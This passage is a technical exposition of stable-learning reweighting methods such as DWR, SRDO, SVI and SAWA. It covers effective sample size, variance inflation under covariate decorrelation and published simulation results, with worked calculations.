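If w* is the exact ratio, L(w) − L(w*) equals half the mean squared difference between w and w* over the training distribution. Minimising this loss therefore minimises the weight error in the finite-sample bound. A classifier trained in the usual way optimises its predicted probabilities instead, and small errors in a probability close to one become large errors in the odds.

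### The adjustment for logistic regression

For a binary outcome, Shen and colleagues modify the weights because logistic regression already gives rows unequal influence. Let p̃(x) be the probability that an initial, unweighted logistic regression assigns to the positive class. Near this initial solution, the logistic loss behaves like a weighted least-squares loss in which row i has the weight

$$\tilde p(x_i)\,\big(1-\tilde p(x_i)\big).$$

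This weight is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% but only 0.0475 when it is 95%. To make the covariates uncorrelated after this built-in weighting, SRDO sets

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\tilde p(x)\,(1-\tilde p(x))}\cdot\frac{P(Z=1\mid x)}{P(Z=0\mid x)}$$

and then fits a logistic regression with the weights w. A row with even odds of being artificial gets a weight of 4 before rescaling if its predicted probability is 50%, 21 if it is 95%, and 101 if it is 99%. Rows that the initial model finds easy can therefore dominate the fit. Shen and colleagues suggest leaving out rows that the initial model predicts correctly with high confidence, to reduce the variance of the weights.

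The adjustment follows from the δ/γ argument about the curvature of the loss, but it may be counterproductive for removing unstable variables. With unlimited data and exact independence weights, logistic regression gives an unstable variable a coefficient of zero without the adjustment. Dividing by p̃(1 − p̃) generally makes the covariates dependent again in the weighted data. If the initial model relied on V, the new weights depend on V and S together, and the coefficient on V may not be zero. An analyst who mainly wants to exclude unstable variables has reason to try the unadjusted odds as well.

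### Removal, cost and tuning

| | DWR | SRDO |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence it targets | Linear correlation between pairs | All dependence, if the estimated ratio is accurate |
| What it learns | One number for each training row | A function that gives a weight for any row |
| Use of the outcomes | In the original joint version | None for linear regression; through the initial model for logistic regression |
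| Main computing cost | Order of np² operations per iteration | Training a classifier on the real and artificial rows |
| Main settings | Penalties on covariances, coefficients, and the spread and sum of weights | The classifier's structure and training, and limits on the weights |

DWR's computation scales as np² because it computes every covariance in each iteration. Going from 10 to 1,000 covariates multiplies this work by 10,000. SRDO doesn't go through the pairs explicitly, but its classification problem becomes statistically harder as the number of covariates grows, because real and shuffled rows can differ in more ways.

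The original DWR takes more work to tune. Kuang and colleagues tried five values, from 0.01 to 100, for each of four penalties, which gives 625 combinations. Xu and colleagues tried only nine combinations for their simpler version and three limits on the weights for SRDO, although they kept the structure of SRDO's classifier fixed.

A practical advantage of DWR is that its loss measures the correlations it tries to remove, so the analyst can see whether they are close to zero. SRDO's classification loss does not measure them directly, and good classification does not ensure that the weighted covariances are small in a particular sample. With either method, the analyst can compute these covariances after weighting, which takes little computation. This check can detect remaining correlations, but it cannot establish that the covariates are independent.

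### SRDO's simulation with varying correlation

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on ten normally distributed covariates arranged in five correlated pairs. They trained on 1,000 examples and tested in environments with different correlations within the pairs. All ten covariates had coefficients between 0.2 and 1 in size, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

In the table below, coefficient error is the sum of the absolute errors in the ten coefficients. Prediction error is the average error over the test environments, with the stability error in brackets.

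| Training correlation | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, SRDO | Prediction error, least squares | Prediction error, SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.528 | 1.402 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
| 0.7 | 1.896 | 1.759 | 1.261 (0.101) | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 0.9 | 2.964 | 2.544 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |

The advantage of SRDO grew with the training correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, its prediction error was 17% lower than that of least squares. The lasso and three related methods did no better than least squares at that correlation, although two of them were designed for correlated covariates. Those two assume that only one covariate in a correlated group matters, but here both correlated covariates did. When the test correlation was close to the training correlation, all the methods performed about equally well.

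SRDO could only approximate the exact weights in this simulation. For a pair with a correlation of 0.9, a row with the values 1 and −1 would need a weight of about 3,500. The difference between those values is about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean of zero, so 1,000 examples would almost never include such a row. For normally distributed pairs, the exact weights have an infinite mean square at any correlation of 0.5 or more.

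The printed description of the simulation has a more serious problem. The term that the linear model is supposed to omit is

$$b(X)=Xv,$$

where v is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix that belongs to its smallest eigenvalue. This term is linear in the covariates, so the outcome is

$$Y=X(\beta+v)+\varepsilon,$$

and a linear regression is correctly specified. Both weighted and unweighted least squares then estimate β + v. Because the weights depend only on the covariates, this holds on average in small samples too. Weighting could add noise to the estimates but could not bring them closer to β.

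The reported results do not match this formula. If v were the same in training and testing, ordinary least squares would have a prediction error between about 1.00 and 1.05 in every environment, but the reported average is 1.476. Its coefficient error, measured against β, would be about 2.7 at all three training correlations, but the reported errors rise from 1.53 to 2.96. SRDO's coefficient error is lower at all three correlations, and it remained lower with 10,000 examples.

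Recomputing v for each test environment would not resolve the discrepancy. It would change the relation between the outcome and the covariates, which violates covariate shift, but the models fitted to the training data would stay the same, so weighting would still have no bias to remove.

The least-squares coefficient errors resemble 1/γ, which is 1.41, 1.83 and 3.16 at the three correlations. A non-linear term of size about 1 could produce such a pattern, and weighting could then help. The experiment may have used a different term from the printed one, although Shen and colleagues give the same linear formula in the published conference version. Without knowing what the model omitted, one cannot treat the fall from 1.476 to 1.225 as a measure of how well SRDO corrects misspecification.

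### A comparison on non-linear outcomes

The synthetic test by Xu and colleagues gives clearer evidence, because its omitted terms are explicitly non-linear. They generated five stable and five unstable covariates and limited all values to the range from −2 to 2. The outcome was a linear function of the stable covariates plus noise and one of two additional terms:

- a small neural network with random parameters, applied to S₁, S₂ and S₃
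- the polynomial term S₁S₂S₃/4.

To create a spurious correlation, they preferentially kept examples in which two unstable covariates were close to the noise-free outcome. In environments with a reversed correlation, they kept examples in which those covariates were close to the negative of that outcome. They repeated training at seven strengths of spurious correlation, with 10,000 examples each time. For the neural-network outcome, they averaged results over five random networks.

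Xu and colleagues used the weighted regression only to rank the covariates and choose five. They then trained a neural network on those five and tested it in ten environments, half of which had a reversed correlation. The test therefore measures how well DWR and SRDO identify stable covariates, not how well the weighted linear models predict.

Both methods ranked the stable covariates higher than eight alternatives did, including least squares, the lasso, random forests and gradient boosting. Their prediction errors were also the lowest on average and the most stable. In a separate analysis at four strengths of spurious correlation, SRDO ranked all five stable covariates above all five unstable ones for both outcomes.

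The two methods differed mainly with the neural-network outcome. When the spurious correlation was strong, DWR failed to identify the stable covariates, while SRDO did much better. DWR performed well with the polynomial outcome.

Removing only linear correlation was probably not enough because of how Xu and colleagues selected examples. Their selection makes the unstable covariates V depend on the noise-free outcome. If that outcome is nearly linear in S, most of the dependence between S and V is also linear, so DWR can remove it. But part of the dependence remains after DWR removes the linear correlation if the outcome is strongly curved.

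The polynomial outcome was nearly linear. Before selection, S₁S₂S₃/4 has a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with about 1 for the linear part. The earlier DWR simulation used the same product without dividing it by four. DWR's success here is therefore only weak evidence of how it handles polynomial terms large enough to dominate the outcome.

The test has other limits. It used a generous 1,000 examples per covariate. Three of its five authors also wrote the SRDO paper. Its data satisfied covariate shift by construction, so it compares the methods only when their main assumption holds.

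*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* similarly uses DWR where a linear function dominates the outcome and SRDO where the relation is non-linear. An analyst will not know in advance which case applies, but can compare a linear model with a flexible one on held-out training data. If the flexible model predicts much better, linear decorrelation alone is a doubtful choice. A small difference is less informative, because V may be acting as a proxy for the term missing from the linear model.

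## Measuring how much data the weights use up

DWR and SRDO both sacrifice precision to make the covariates more independent. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which was 360 for 1,000 rows in the eight-cell example. Figures below without a named source are direct calculations from the formulas, not published results.

### Deriving the effective sample size

Suppose each outcome contains independent noise εᵢ with variance σ², and the weights do not depend on that noise. The noise in a weighted average of the outcomes is Σwᵢεᵢ/Σwᵢ, and its variance is

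$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

An ordinary average of m rows has noise variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{n}{\frac1n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The second form holds when the weights average one. The mean squared weight is then one plus the variance of the weights, so the formula gives n when the weights are equal and less than n when they vary.

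Leslie Kish proposed the formula in survey statistics in 1965. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* presents it as a "design effect", the factor by which unequal weights inflate the variance of an estimate. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, derived it from a statistical model and interpreted it as a conservative value for the actual effect. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* adds that Kish intended it for weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency. Unequal weights can improve precision if they favour the less noisy rows, but independence weights are chosen without regard to noise, so they would do this only by accident.

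The same formula is common in importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) list the approximations behind its use in that setting. They object that the result does not depend on the quantity being estimated, even though the same weights can work well for one quantity and badly for another. Their objection also applies to stable learning, because the analyst wants regression coefficients rather than an average.

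### The variance of weighted coefficients

Let β_w be the coefficients that weighted least squares would reach with unlimited data, and let r = Y − β_wᵀX be what that model leaves unexplained. The error from a finite sample is

$$\hat\beta-\beta_w=\Big(\sum_i w_ix_ix_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_ix_ir_i,$$

and in large samples its covariance matrix is approximately

$$\frac1n\,A^{-1}BA^{-1},\qquad A=E[w\,XX^{\top}],\qquad B=E[w^2r^2\,XX^{\top}].$$

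If the weighted covariates are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, A is the identity matrix. If r also has the same variance σ² for all covariate values, and the size of the weights is unrelated to the squared covariates, each coefficient has variance σ²/n_eff, so the effective sample size measures the precision of coefficients as well as averages.

Shen and colleagues give the same formula with only the random noise ε in place of r. When the model is misspecified, r also contains the omitted term, which adds to the variance. In the eight-cell example with noise of variance 1 and 1,000 rows, including the omitted product in r raises the standard errors from 0.032 to 0.037 without weights and from 0.053 to 0.075 with them. Weighting then multiplies the variance by about 4.1 instead of 2.78, because V accounts for most of the omitted product in the unweighted model but not in the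 weighted one.

### Bias against noise

Shen and colleagues combine both sources of error in one bound. With γ̃² for the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, δ for the largest size of the omitted term and σ for the standard deviation of the noise, the length of the coefficient error is

$$O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{E[w^2]}}{\tilde\gamma\sqrt n}\right).$$

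The bias term on the left does not depend on the sample size, and weights that bring γ̃ close to one reduce it to the order of δ. The noise term on the right grows with the root mean squared weight and shrinks with √n. If the mean squared weight quadruples, the analyst needs four times as many rows to keep the noise term the same.

Weighting therefore suits large samples with a substantial omitted term. In a small sample, the noise it adds may outweigh the bias it removes, a trade-off Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The O notation omits constants, so an analyst can't use the bound to work out how large a sample needs to be.

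### How the cost multiplies across blocks

Five independent copies of the eight-cell block have fifteen covariates in all. The exact weight for a row is the product of its five block weights. Because the blocks are independent, the overall mean squared weight is also the product of the five blocks' mean squared weights.

| Blocks | Covariates | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size for 1,000 rows |
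|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.72 | 130 |
| 3 | 9 | 21.4 | 47 |
| 4 | 12 | 59.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 | 165 | 6 |

No block has become harder to balance. The cost comes from balancing all of them at once with a single set of weights.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of the five block outcomes plus noise of variance 1. Without weights, each unstable covariate has a coefficient of 0.8 instead of zero, so the coefficient's mean squared error is about 0.64 at any realistic sample size. Exact weights remove this bias, but the variance formula then gives an error of about 992/n, which is 0.99 for 1,000 rows and 0.10 for 10,000. The two errors are equal near 1,550 rows, and with fewer rows than that, removing the bias makes the estimate worse. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula is less reliable when the effective sample is so small.

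The effective sample size computed from the data can also be far too high. In about 63% of samples of 1,000, no row has the rare combination in four or more blocks. The computed figure is then typically about 49 rather than 6, because the rows that would have received the largest weights are missing. The missing combinations make up 19% of the target distribution.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove two general results about exact density-ratio weights in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. As the sample grows, n_eff/n approaches one divided by the mean squared weight, provided that mean is finite. Adding covariates cannot raise this limit. They study weighting towards a known test distribution, but the proof also covers a target distribution with independent covariates, because dropping one covariate leaves the others independent.

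In their illustration, the test distribution shifts the mean of each of d independent standard normal covariates by λ, and the limiting share is exp(−dλ²). For a shift of half a standard deviation, this share is 8.2% with ten covariates and 0.7% with twenty. Decision trees trained with the exact weights became less accurate as d increased, even though the outcome depended on only one covariate and each training set had a million rows.

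Maia Polo and Vicente also used ten real datasets. They added columns of noise to most of them and created shifts that left an effective sample size below 1%. Decision trees trained with the true weights on all the columns often did worse than trees trained with estimated weights on a few selected columns, so the variance of the weights can harm performance more than errors in estimating them.

*Importance Sampling* (2015) relates the required sample size to two measures of how much the distributions differ. The sample size grows linearly with the χ² divergence, which equals the mean squared weight minus one, and exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because the Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up across independent blocks, the required sample size again multiplies.

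### Correlated normal covariates

With continuous covariates, the amount of data the weights use up can be infinite. For example, two covariates might be standard normal with correlation ρ > 0 in training, and standard normal but independent in the target. Their scaled sum, (X₁ + X₂)/√2, and scaled difference, (X₁ − X₂)/√2, are independent in training, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. In the target, both have variance 1.

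The problem therefore splits into two one-dimensional ones. For a normal variable with training variance v and target variance one, integrating the squared target density divided by the training density gives

$$E[w^2]=\frac{v}{\sqrt{2v-1}},\qquad v>\tfrac12.$$

Multiplying the results for v = 1 + ρ and v = 1 − ρ gives

$$E[w^2]=\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}.$$

At ρ = 0.5, the variance of the difference falls to one half, and the integral becomes infinite. The last column of the next table uses the full variance formula for a correct linear model with constant noise variance.

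| Correlation | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size for 1,000 rows | Variance of each coefficient, relative to least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 955 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 879 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 714 | 2.2 |
| 0.45 | 1.83 | 547 | 4.6 |
| 0.49 | 3.82 | 262 | 38 |
| 0.5 or more | infinite | no stable share | infinite |

The effective sample size understates how much precision the coefficients lose. At a correlation of 0.4, it is 714 out of 1,000 rows, but the coefficients are only as precise as least squares estimates from about 450 rows. The largest weights fall on rows where the two covariates differ most, and those rows already have the most influence on the slopes.

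The bound from Shen and colleagues does not capture this effect. Ignoring constants, weighting at a correlation of 0.4 would lower the bound's noise term from 1.29σ/√n to 1.18σ/√n, although the true variance more than doubles. The derivation assumes covariate vectors have length at most one, which normal covariates violate.

The effective sample size computed from a sample always lies between 1 and n, so it can't reveal that the weights have an infinite mean square, as Elvira and colleagues point out. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) estimates a tail index k̂ from the largest weights and treats the effective sample size as unreliable when k̂ exceeds one half. For the exact weights of two jointly normal covariates, the true tail index equals their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, ten times as many rows would raise the effective sample size by only about 60%.

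A different target can keep the cost finite. If the target is a pair of independent normal variables with variance s² instead of one, the one-dimensional formula becomes

$$E[w^2]=\frac{v}{s\sqrt{2v-s^2}},$$

which is finite for both the sum and the difference when s² < 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is 0.2. With s² = 0.1, the mean squared weight is 3.1, the effective sample size is 320 for 1,000 rows, and no weight exceeds 4.4. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, likewise rely on a density ratio that is bounded for most points to control the variance of weighted averages.

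The narrower target still makes V independent of S, so the zero-coefficient result applies. But the covariates vary much less, which makes slopes harder to estimate and raises each coefficient's variance to about 4.5 times its least-squares value. The fitted line also describes the relation near the average covariate values, so it may be a poor guide to extreme cases if the true relation is curved.

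In the target distribution that SRDO creates by shuffling the table, each covariate keeps its original distribution. Shen and colleagues use a different target to prove that decorrelating weights exist, a uniform distribution over the range of the covariates. They assume that the density ratio between this target and the training data is bounded. The proof does not cover their simulation, because its covariates are normal and have no finite range.

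### Why correlations among stable variables waste data

To exclude the unstable variables, the weights only need to remove their correlations with the stable ones. DWR and SRDO also remove the correlations within each group, which can use up far more data.

Suppose S₁ and S₂ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and agree in 95% of cases. V agrees with S₁ in 80% of cases, whether or not S₂ also agrees with S₁. Making V independent of S₁ and S₂ together requires weights of 0.625 where V agrees with S₁ and 2.5 where it doesn't, with a mean square of 1.56. Making S₁ and S₂ independent of each other as well multiplies those weights by 0.526 where S₁ and S₂ agree and by 10 where they don't, which raises the mean square to 8.22. For 1,000 rows, the effective sample size is 640 with the first set of weights and 122 with the second.

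Decorrelating S₁ and S₂ uses up more data without helping to exclude V. It can still help when the correlation between S₁ and S₂ changes between environments. A misspecified model can then attribute part of one stable variable's effect to the other, and decorrelating them limits the resulting error. This was the only benefit that weighting could offer in SRDO's simulation, because all ten covariates affected the outcome.

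*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* measured DWR's effective sample size in a simulation with correlations of 0.9 among the stable variables. When the sample was small, the effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the number of rows. The next section covers methods that leave such correlations in place.

### What happens as the sample grows

Shen and colleagues varied the sample size in their simulation with five pairs of normal covariates, keeping the correlation within pairs at 0.9. Stability errors are in brackets.

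| Training examples | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, SRDO | Prediction error, least squares | Prediction error, SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.241 | 3.421 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 2,000 | 3.184 | 2.810 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
| 10,000 | 3.168 | 2.762 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

When both methods had 500 examples, SRDO's coefficient error was 6% higher than that of least squares, and with 10,000 it was 13% lower. The error of least squares hardly changed between the two sample sizes, as one would expect if most of it were bias. Shen and colleagues attribute SRDO's poor result in the small sample to variance inflation.

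The pattern fits the bound, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because the printed formula for the omitted term is linear. SRDO's error also didn't fall steadily with more examples. With the same settings, it was 2.544 with 1,000 examples, lower than with 10,000. The exact weights have an infinite mean square at this correlation, so SRDO's results must depend on how much its classifier smooths them.

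Yu and colleagues provide a clearer test, with an omitted product of three stable covariates and correlations of 0.9 among the stable variables.

| Training examples | Coefficient error: least squares | DWR | SRDO | Average error: least squares | DWR | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.895 | 1.432 | 0.781 | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.405 |
| 2,000 | 0.815 | 0.693 | 0.961 | 0.388 | 0.464 | 0.410 |
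| 15,000 | 0.765 | 0.614 | 0.644 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.428 |

With 1,000 examples, DWR's coefficient error was 60% higher than that of least squares, but with 15,000 it was 20% lower. Least squares still had the lowest average prediction error at every sample size, even though the test environments included reversed correlations. The weighted methods had lower stability errors. With 15,000 examples, these were 0.038 for DWR and 0.030 for SRDO, compared with 0.045 for least squares.

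With a stronger spurious correlation, DWR can have a lower error than least squares if there are enough examples. In the simulation from *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, DWR's average error was 0.586 with 1,000 examples, compared with 0.435 for least squares. With 2,000 examples it was 0.421, slightly below the 0.428 of least squares.

### Warning signs

An analyst can check for excessive variance before using a weighted model. Several signs suggest that the weights have used up too much of the data:

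- A few rows hold much of the total weight. In the five-block example, a single row with the rare combination in four blocks would typically hold about 30% of it. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, warn that under strong correlation the model may essentially learn from such rows alone.
- The coefficients change noticeably when the analyst repeats the weighting with another random seed. This can happen with both DWR and SRDO.
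- The effective sample size is small relative to the number of coefficients. Six effective rows can't determine fifteen coefficients, whatever the nominal sample size.
- The effective sample size barely rises as the analyst adds rows, or k̂ exceeds one half. Either suggests that the exact weights have an infinite or very large mean square.

Runs with different seeds all use the same rows, so agreement between them doesn't show how much the result depends on which rows happened to be in the data. Repeating the whole procedure on bootstrap samples, which draw rows at random with replacement, also measures this dependence.

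A high effective sample size can mean that the weights barely change the sample, as with the equal weights that satisfy DWR's target in the eight-cell example. The analyst therefore also needs a measure of the dependence that remains after weighting, and it must detect more than pairwise correlation.

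## Ways to keep the variance down

The simplest ways to reduce the variance leave DWR or SRDO unchanged and limit the weights. Four other methods are more elaborate: one decorrelates fewer pairs of covariates, one combines weighting with covariate selection, one averages several sets of weights, and one replaces decorrelation with random weights. Figures without a named source are again direct calculations.

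### Clipping, penalties and subsampling

Clipping lowers every weight above a cap to that cap and then rescales the weights to average one. In the eight-cell example, the exact weights are 0.556 for the common rows and 5 for the rare ones. With a cap of 3, they become 0.694 and 3.75 after rescaling.

A penalty on the squared weights has a similar but more gradual effect. Suppose the analyst adds S₁S₂ as a column and minimises the square of its covariance with V plus 0.1 times the mean squared weight. The rare rows then get a weight of 4.13.

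Balanced subsampling discards rows instead of weighting them. Here the analyst would keep all 100 rare rows and a random 100 of the 900 common ones.

| Treatment of 1,000 rows | Coefficient on V | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| Weights capped at 3 | 0.25 | 543 |
| Penalty of 0.1 on the mean squared weight | 0.17 | 479 |
| Exact weights | 0 | 360 |
| Balanced subsample | 0 | 200 |

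Subsampling removes the dependence as well as exact weighting does, but it wastes more data. With continuous covariates, the analyst can keep each row with a probability proportional to its weight. If the weights average one, about n/w_max rows remain, where w_max is the largest weight. The effective sample size of the weighted data is at least that large, so subsampling mainly suits software or models that can't use weights properly.

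In this example, if the outcome has noise of variance 1, the large-sample variance formula implies that clipping the weights at 3 improves the estimate of V's coefficient only below about 20 rows. With more rows, the bias that clipping leaves outweighs the noise it removes. Clipping makes more sense when a few rows would otherwise dominate the fit, as in the five-block example, where a row with four rare combinations gets a weight of 347. After clipping, the analyst should measure the remaining dependence again, because clipping reduces the weight of the rows that most offset the spurious correlation.

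### Decorrelating only between groups

Removing the correlations among stable variables mostly wastes data, as the earlier calculations showed. *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) introduces a method, DVD, that leaves such correlations in place. It clusters the covariates according to how stable their correlations are across environments, then learns weights that remove only the correlations between clusters. In the notation of DWR, the loss becomes

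$$\sum_{c(j)\neq c(k)}C_{jk}(W)^2,$$

where c(j) is the cluster of covariate j. Forty covariates in two equal clusters leave 400 covariances to remove instead of 780.

The clustering needs covariates from several environments, but no outcomes. An analyst with sale prices only for old houses could still use descriptions of newer houses for the clustering. Yu and colleagues point out that each row also needs an environment label.

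In the earlier example, S₁ and S₂ agree in 95% of cases and V agrees with S₁ in 80%. A second environment might have the same agreement between S₁ and S₂, but V might agree with S₁ in only 30% of cases. The correlation between S₁ and S₂ would then be 0.9 in both environments, while the correlation between S₁ and V would fall from 0.6 to −0.4. Clustering would group S₁ with S₂ and leave V separate. With this grouping, 1,000 rows would count as 640 instead of 122, by the earlier calculation.

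Separating two stable variables by mistake during clustering only wastes data, but grouping an unstable variable with a stable one leaves the spurious correlation untouched. This second mistake will happen if the correlation between the two variables is the same in every observed environment and changes only later. It is also more likely with small samples. With 200 rows per environment and a correlation near zero, the difference between two estimated correlations has a standard error of about 0.1, so a true change of 0.1 would usually go unnoticed.

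In the eight-cell example, where every pairwise correlation is zero in both environments, the clustering would have no information to work with.

The 2020 paper reports better coefficient estimates and more stable predictions on synthetic and real data. The papers on the three methods below do not compare against DVD, so whether it outperforms them is unknown. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar "differentiated" decorrelation in DGNN, a neural network for data made up of linked nodes.

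### Selecting covariates and reweighting in turn

Sparse Variable Independence (SVI) tries to learn from the training data alone which correlations it can leave in place. It alternates between weighting the samples and using the outcomes to select covariates.

The selection step multiplies each covariate by a random gate between zero and one:

$$m_j=\max\{0,\min\{1,\mu_j+\epsilon_j\}\},\qquad \epsilon_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

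Training adjusts μⱼ along with the model's other parameters. The objective is the weighted prediction loss plus a penalty on the expected number of open gates, so a covariate that contributes little to prediction ends up with a closed gate. The method treats μⱼ as the probability that covariate j is stable. For a linear model, it proceeds as follows:

1. Learn a set of weights with DWR, treating all pairs of covariates alike.
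2. Train the model and the gates on the weighted data.
3. Average each μⱼ over the last few rounds and compute $A_{jk}=1-\mu_j\mu_k$ for every pair.
4. Learn new weights by minimising $\sum_{j\neq k}(A_{jk}C_{jk})^2$, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Keep the covariates whose μⱼ exceeds a threshold and fit a new model to them.

If two covariates both have μ = 0.9, A is 0.19, and their squared covariance counts for only about 4% of its original amount. If one has μ = 0.9 and the other has μ = 0.1, their squared covariance still counts for 83%. The new weights therefore mostly preserve correlations between covariates that look stable.

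According to Yu and colleagues, the last step in the linear case is to fit an ordinary least-squares regression on the selected covariates. This regression weights every row equally, so the variance of the sample weights can affect which covariates are selected but not the precision of the final fit.

#### Why imperfect weights can be enough

The theorem behind SVI, mentioned earlier, states exactly how weak the correlations between stable and unstable variables have to be. For every unstable variable, the condition is

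$$\left|\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)\,\mathrm{Cov}(S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\right|<1.$$

To check the condition, the analyst regresses V on the stable variables, reverses the sign of the coefficient on any stable variable that has a negative effect on the outcome, and adds up the coefficients. The condition holds if the total lies between −1 and 1. Suppose V has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two uncorrelated, standardised stable variables, and both have positive effects. The total is 1.4, so the lasso may keep V however large the sample is. Weights that halve both correlations are enough to meet the condition, because they reduce the total to 0.7.

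The theorem covers a single selection with the lasso, whereas SVI uses gates and repeats the selection. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* acknowledges that the full procedure's convergence is hard to analyse and offers experiments instead. In a run with ten covariates and 3,000 rows, the weights at first removed much of the correlation among the stable variables. Over later rounds that correlation largely returned, while the correlation between stable and unstable variables disappeared.

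#### The risk of an early mistake

A gate measures whether a covariate helps to predict the outcome in the weighted data. This is evidence of stability only if the weights have already removed the spurious correlation. If the first weights don't remove it, V may get a μ of 0.9, and the next weights will do little to reduce its correlation with the stable variables. V then remains useful for prediction and its gate stays open. Averaging μ over several rounds slows this feedback but cannot rule it out.

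Wrongly closing a stable variable's gate is easier to correct. The weights still decorrelate that variable from the others, which reduces the effective sample size, but the gate can reopen in a later round.

Using the outcomes is less risky in SVI than in the original DWR, where a sample's weight can depend on its own prediction error. The outcomes affect SVI's weights only through the gate values, one per covariate, so SVI has little ability to discard particular rows that fit badly.

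#### Results for SVI

In the SVI paper's linear simulation, the stable variables have correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the outcome includes a product of three of them that the fitted model omits. The table gives average errors over the test environments, with stability errors in brackets.

| Method | 1,000 rows | 1,500 rows | 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 (0.084) | 0.411 (0.072) | 0.428 (0.084) |
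| Gates without weights | 0.498 (0.133) | 0.435 (0.090) | 0.471 (0.116) |
| DWR | 0.586 (0.043) | 0.565 (0.044) | 0.421 (0.027) |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 (0.023) | 0.388 (0.043) | 0.380 (0.038) |
| SVI, all rounds | 0.356 (0.020) | 0.369 (0.030) | 0.357 (0.013) |

Selection alone did worse than least squares, and weighting alone also did worse at 1,000 and 1,500 rows. One round of both did better than least squares at every sample size. Further rounds reduced the error by another 5% to 6%, so most of the gain over DWR in the smaller samples came from selecting covariates and refitting, and less from preserving the correlations among the stable variables.

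For non-linear models, SVI takes its weights from SRDO and runs only one round, because SRDO's shuffling has no obvious way to leave particular pairs of covariates correlated. With 25,000 rows and the strongest spurious correlation tested, SVI's average error was 0.126, against 0.469 for SRDO and 0.498 for an unweighted neural network. Using the gates without weights already reduced the error to 0.208.

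On the house-price data, SVI had lower errors than the competing methods in four of the five later building periods. In a census task, the researchers trained models on data from white women to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The methods hardly differed on other groups of women. All were less accurate on men, but SVI's accuracy fell the least.

SVI still requires the weights to decorrelate the unstable variables from one another, even if that takes a lot of data. For example, two covariates with μ = 0.1 have an A of 0.99. Yu and colleagues state that the method assumes correlations among the unstable variables are weak. When they raised those correlations to 0.7, SVI's average error with 1,000 rows was 0.706, worse than the 0.602 of least squares. With 2,000 rows, SVI's error was 0.458, while that of least squares was still 0.602.

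### Averaging several sets of weights

Sample Weight Averaging (SAWA), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs neither environment labels nor outcomes. The analyst runs the same weighting method several times from different random starting points, averages the weights that each row receives, and fits one model with the averages. The random starting point is the initial weights in DWR and the classifier's initial parameters in SRDO.

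The runs differ because many sets of weights satisfy DWR almost equally well. The argument for averaging them comes from bagging, an older technique that averages models trained on random resamples of the data. Suppose a row's weight has variance τ² from one run to another, and any two runs have correlation c, where the variation covers both the training sample and the starting point. The variance of the average over K runs is

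$$\tau^2\left(\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,c\right).$$

With c = 0.5, averaging ten runs reduces the variance to 0.55τ², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505τ². The remaining variance persists because all the runs use the same rows. Averaging also does not change any systematic error in the weighting method. In the experiments, the gains became negligible after about ten runs, and Yu and colleagues used ten throughout.

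Averaging several sets of weights also raises the effective sample size. If each set has a mean square of 5, a sample of 1,000 rows has an effective size of 200. If the correlation between any two sets across the rows is 0.25, averaging ten sets lowers the mean square to 2.3 and raises the effective size to 435.

#### What happens to independence

Averaging sets of weights that each make the covariates independent may not keep them independent. Suppose one set makes two binary covariates independent, each with an 80% chance of being 1, and another makes them independent, each with a 20% chance. Under the average weights, each covariate is 1 half the time, but both are 1 in 34% of cases instead of the 25% expected under independence, and their correlation is 0.36.

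The problem arises because the two sets of weights give the covariates different means. Yu and colleagues therefore prove their result for a stricter version of DWR, which also requires every weighted mean to be zero. All the conditions are then linear in the weights, so any average of solutions is also a solution. An analyst who averages weights from ordinary DWR should check the covariances afterwards.

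The result for SRDO assumes that the analyst estimates the density ratio by least squares and that the weight function is linear in its parameters. Very wide neural networks approximately satisfy the second assumption, but the usual SRDO classifier is not wide.

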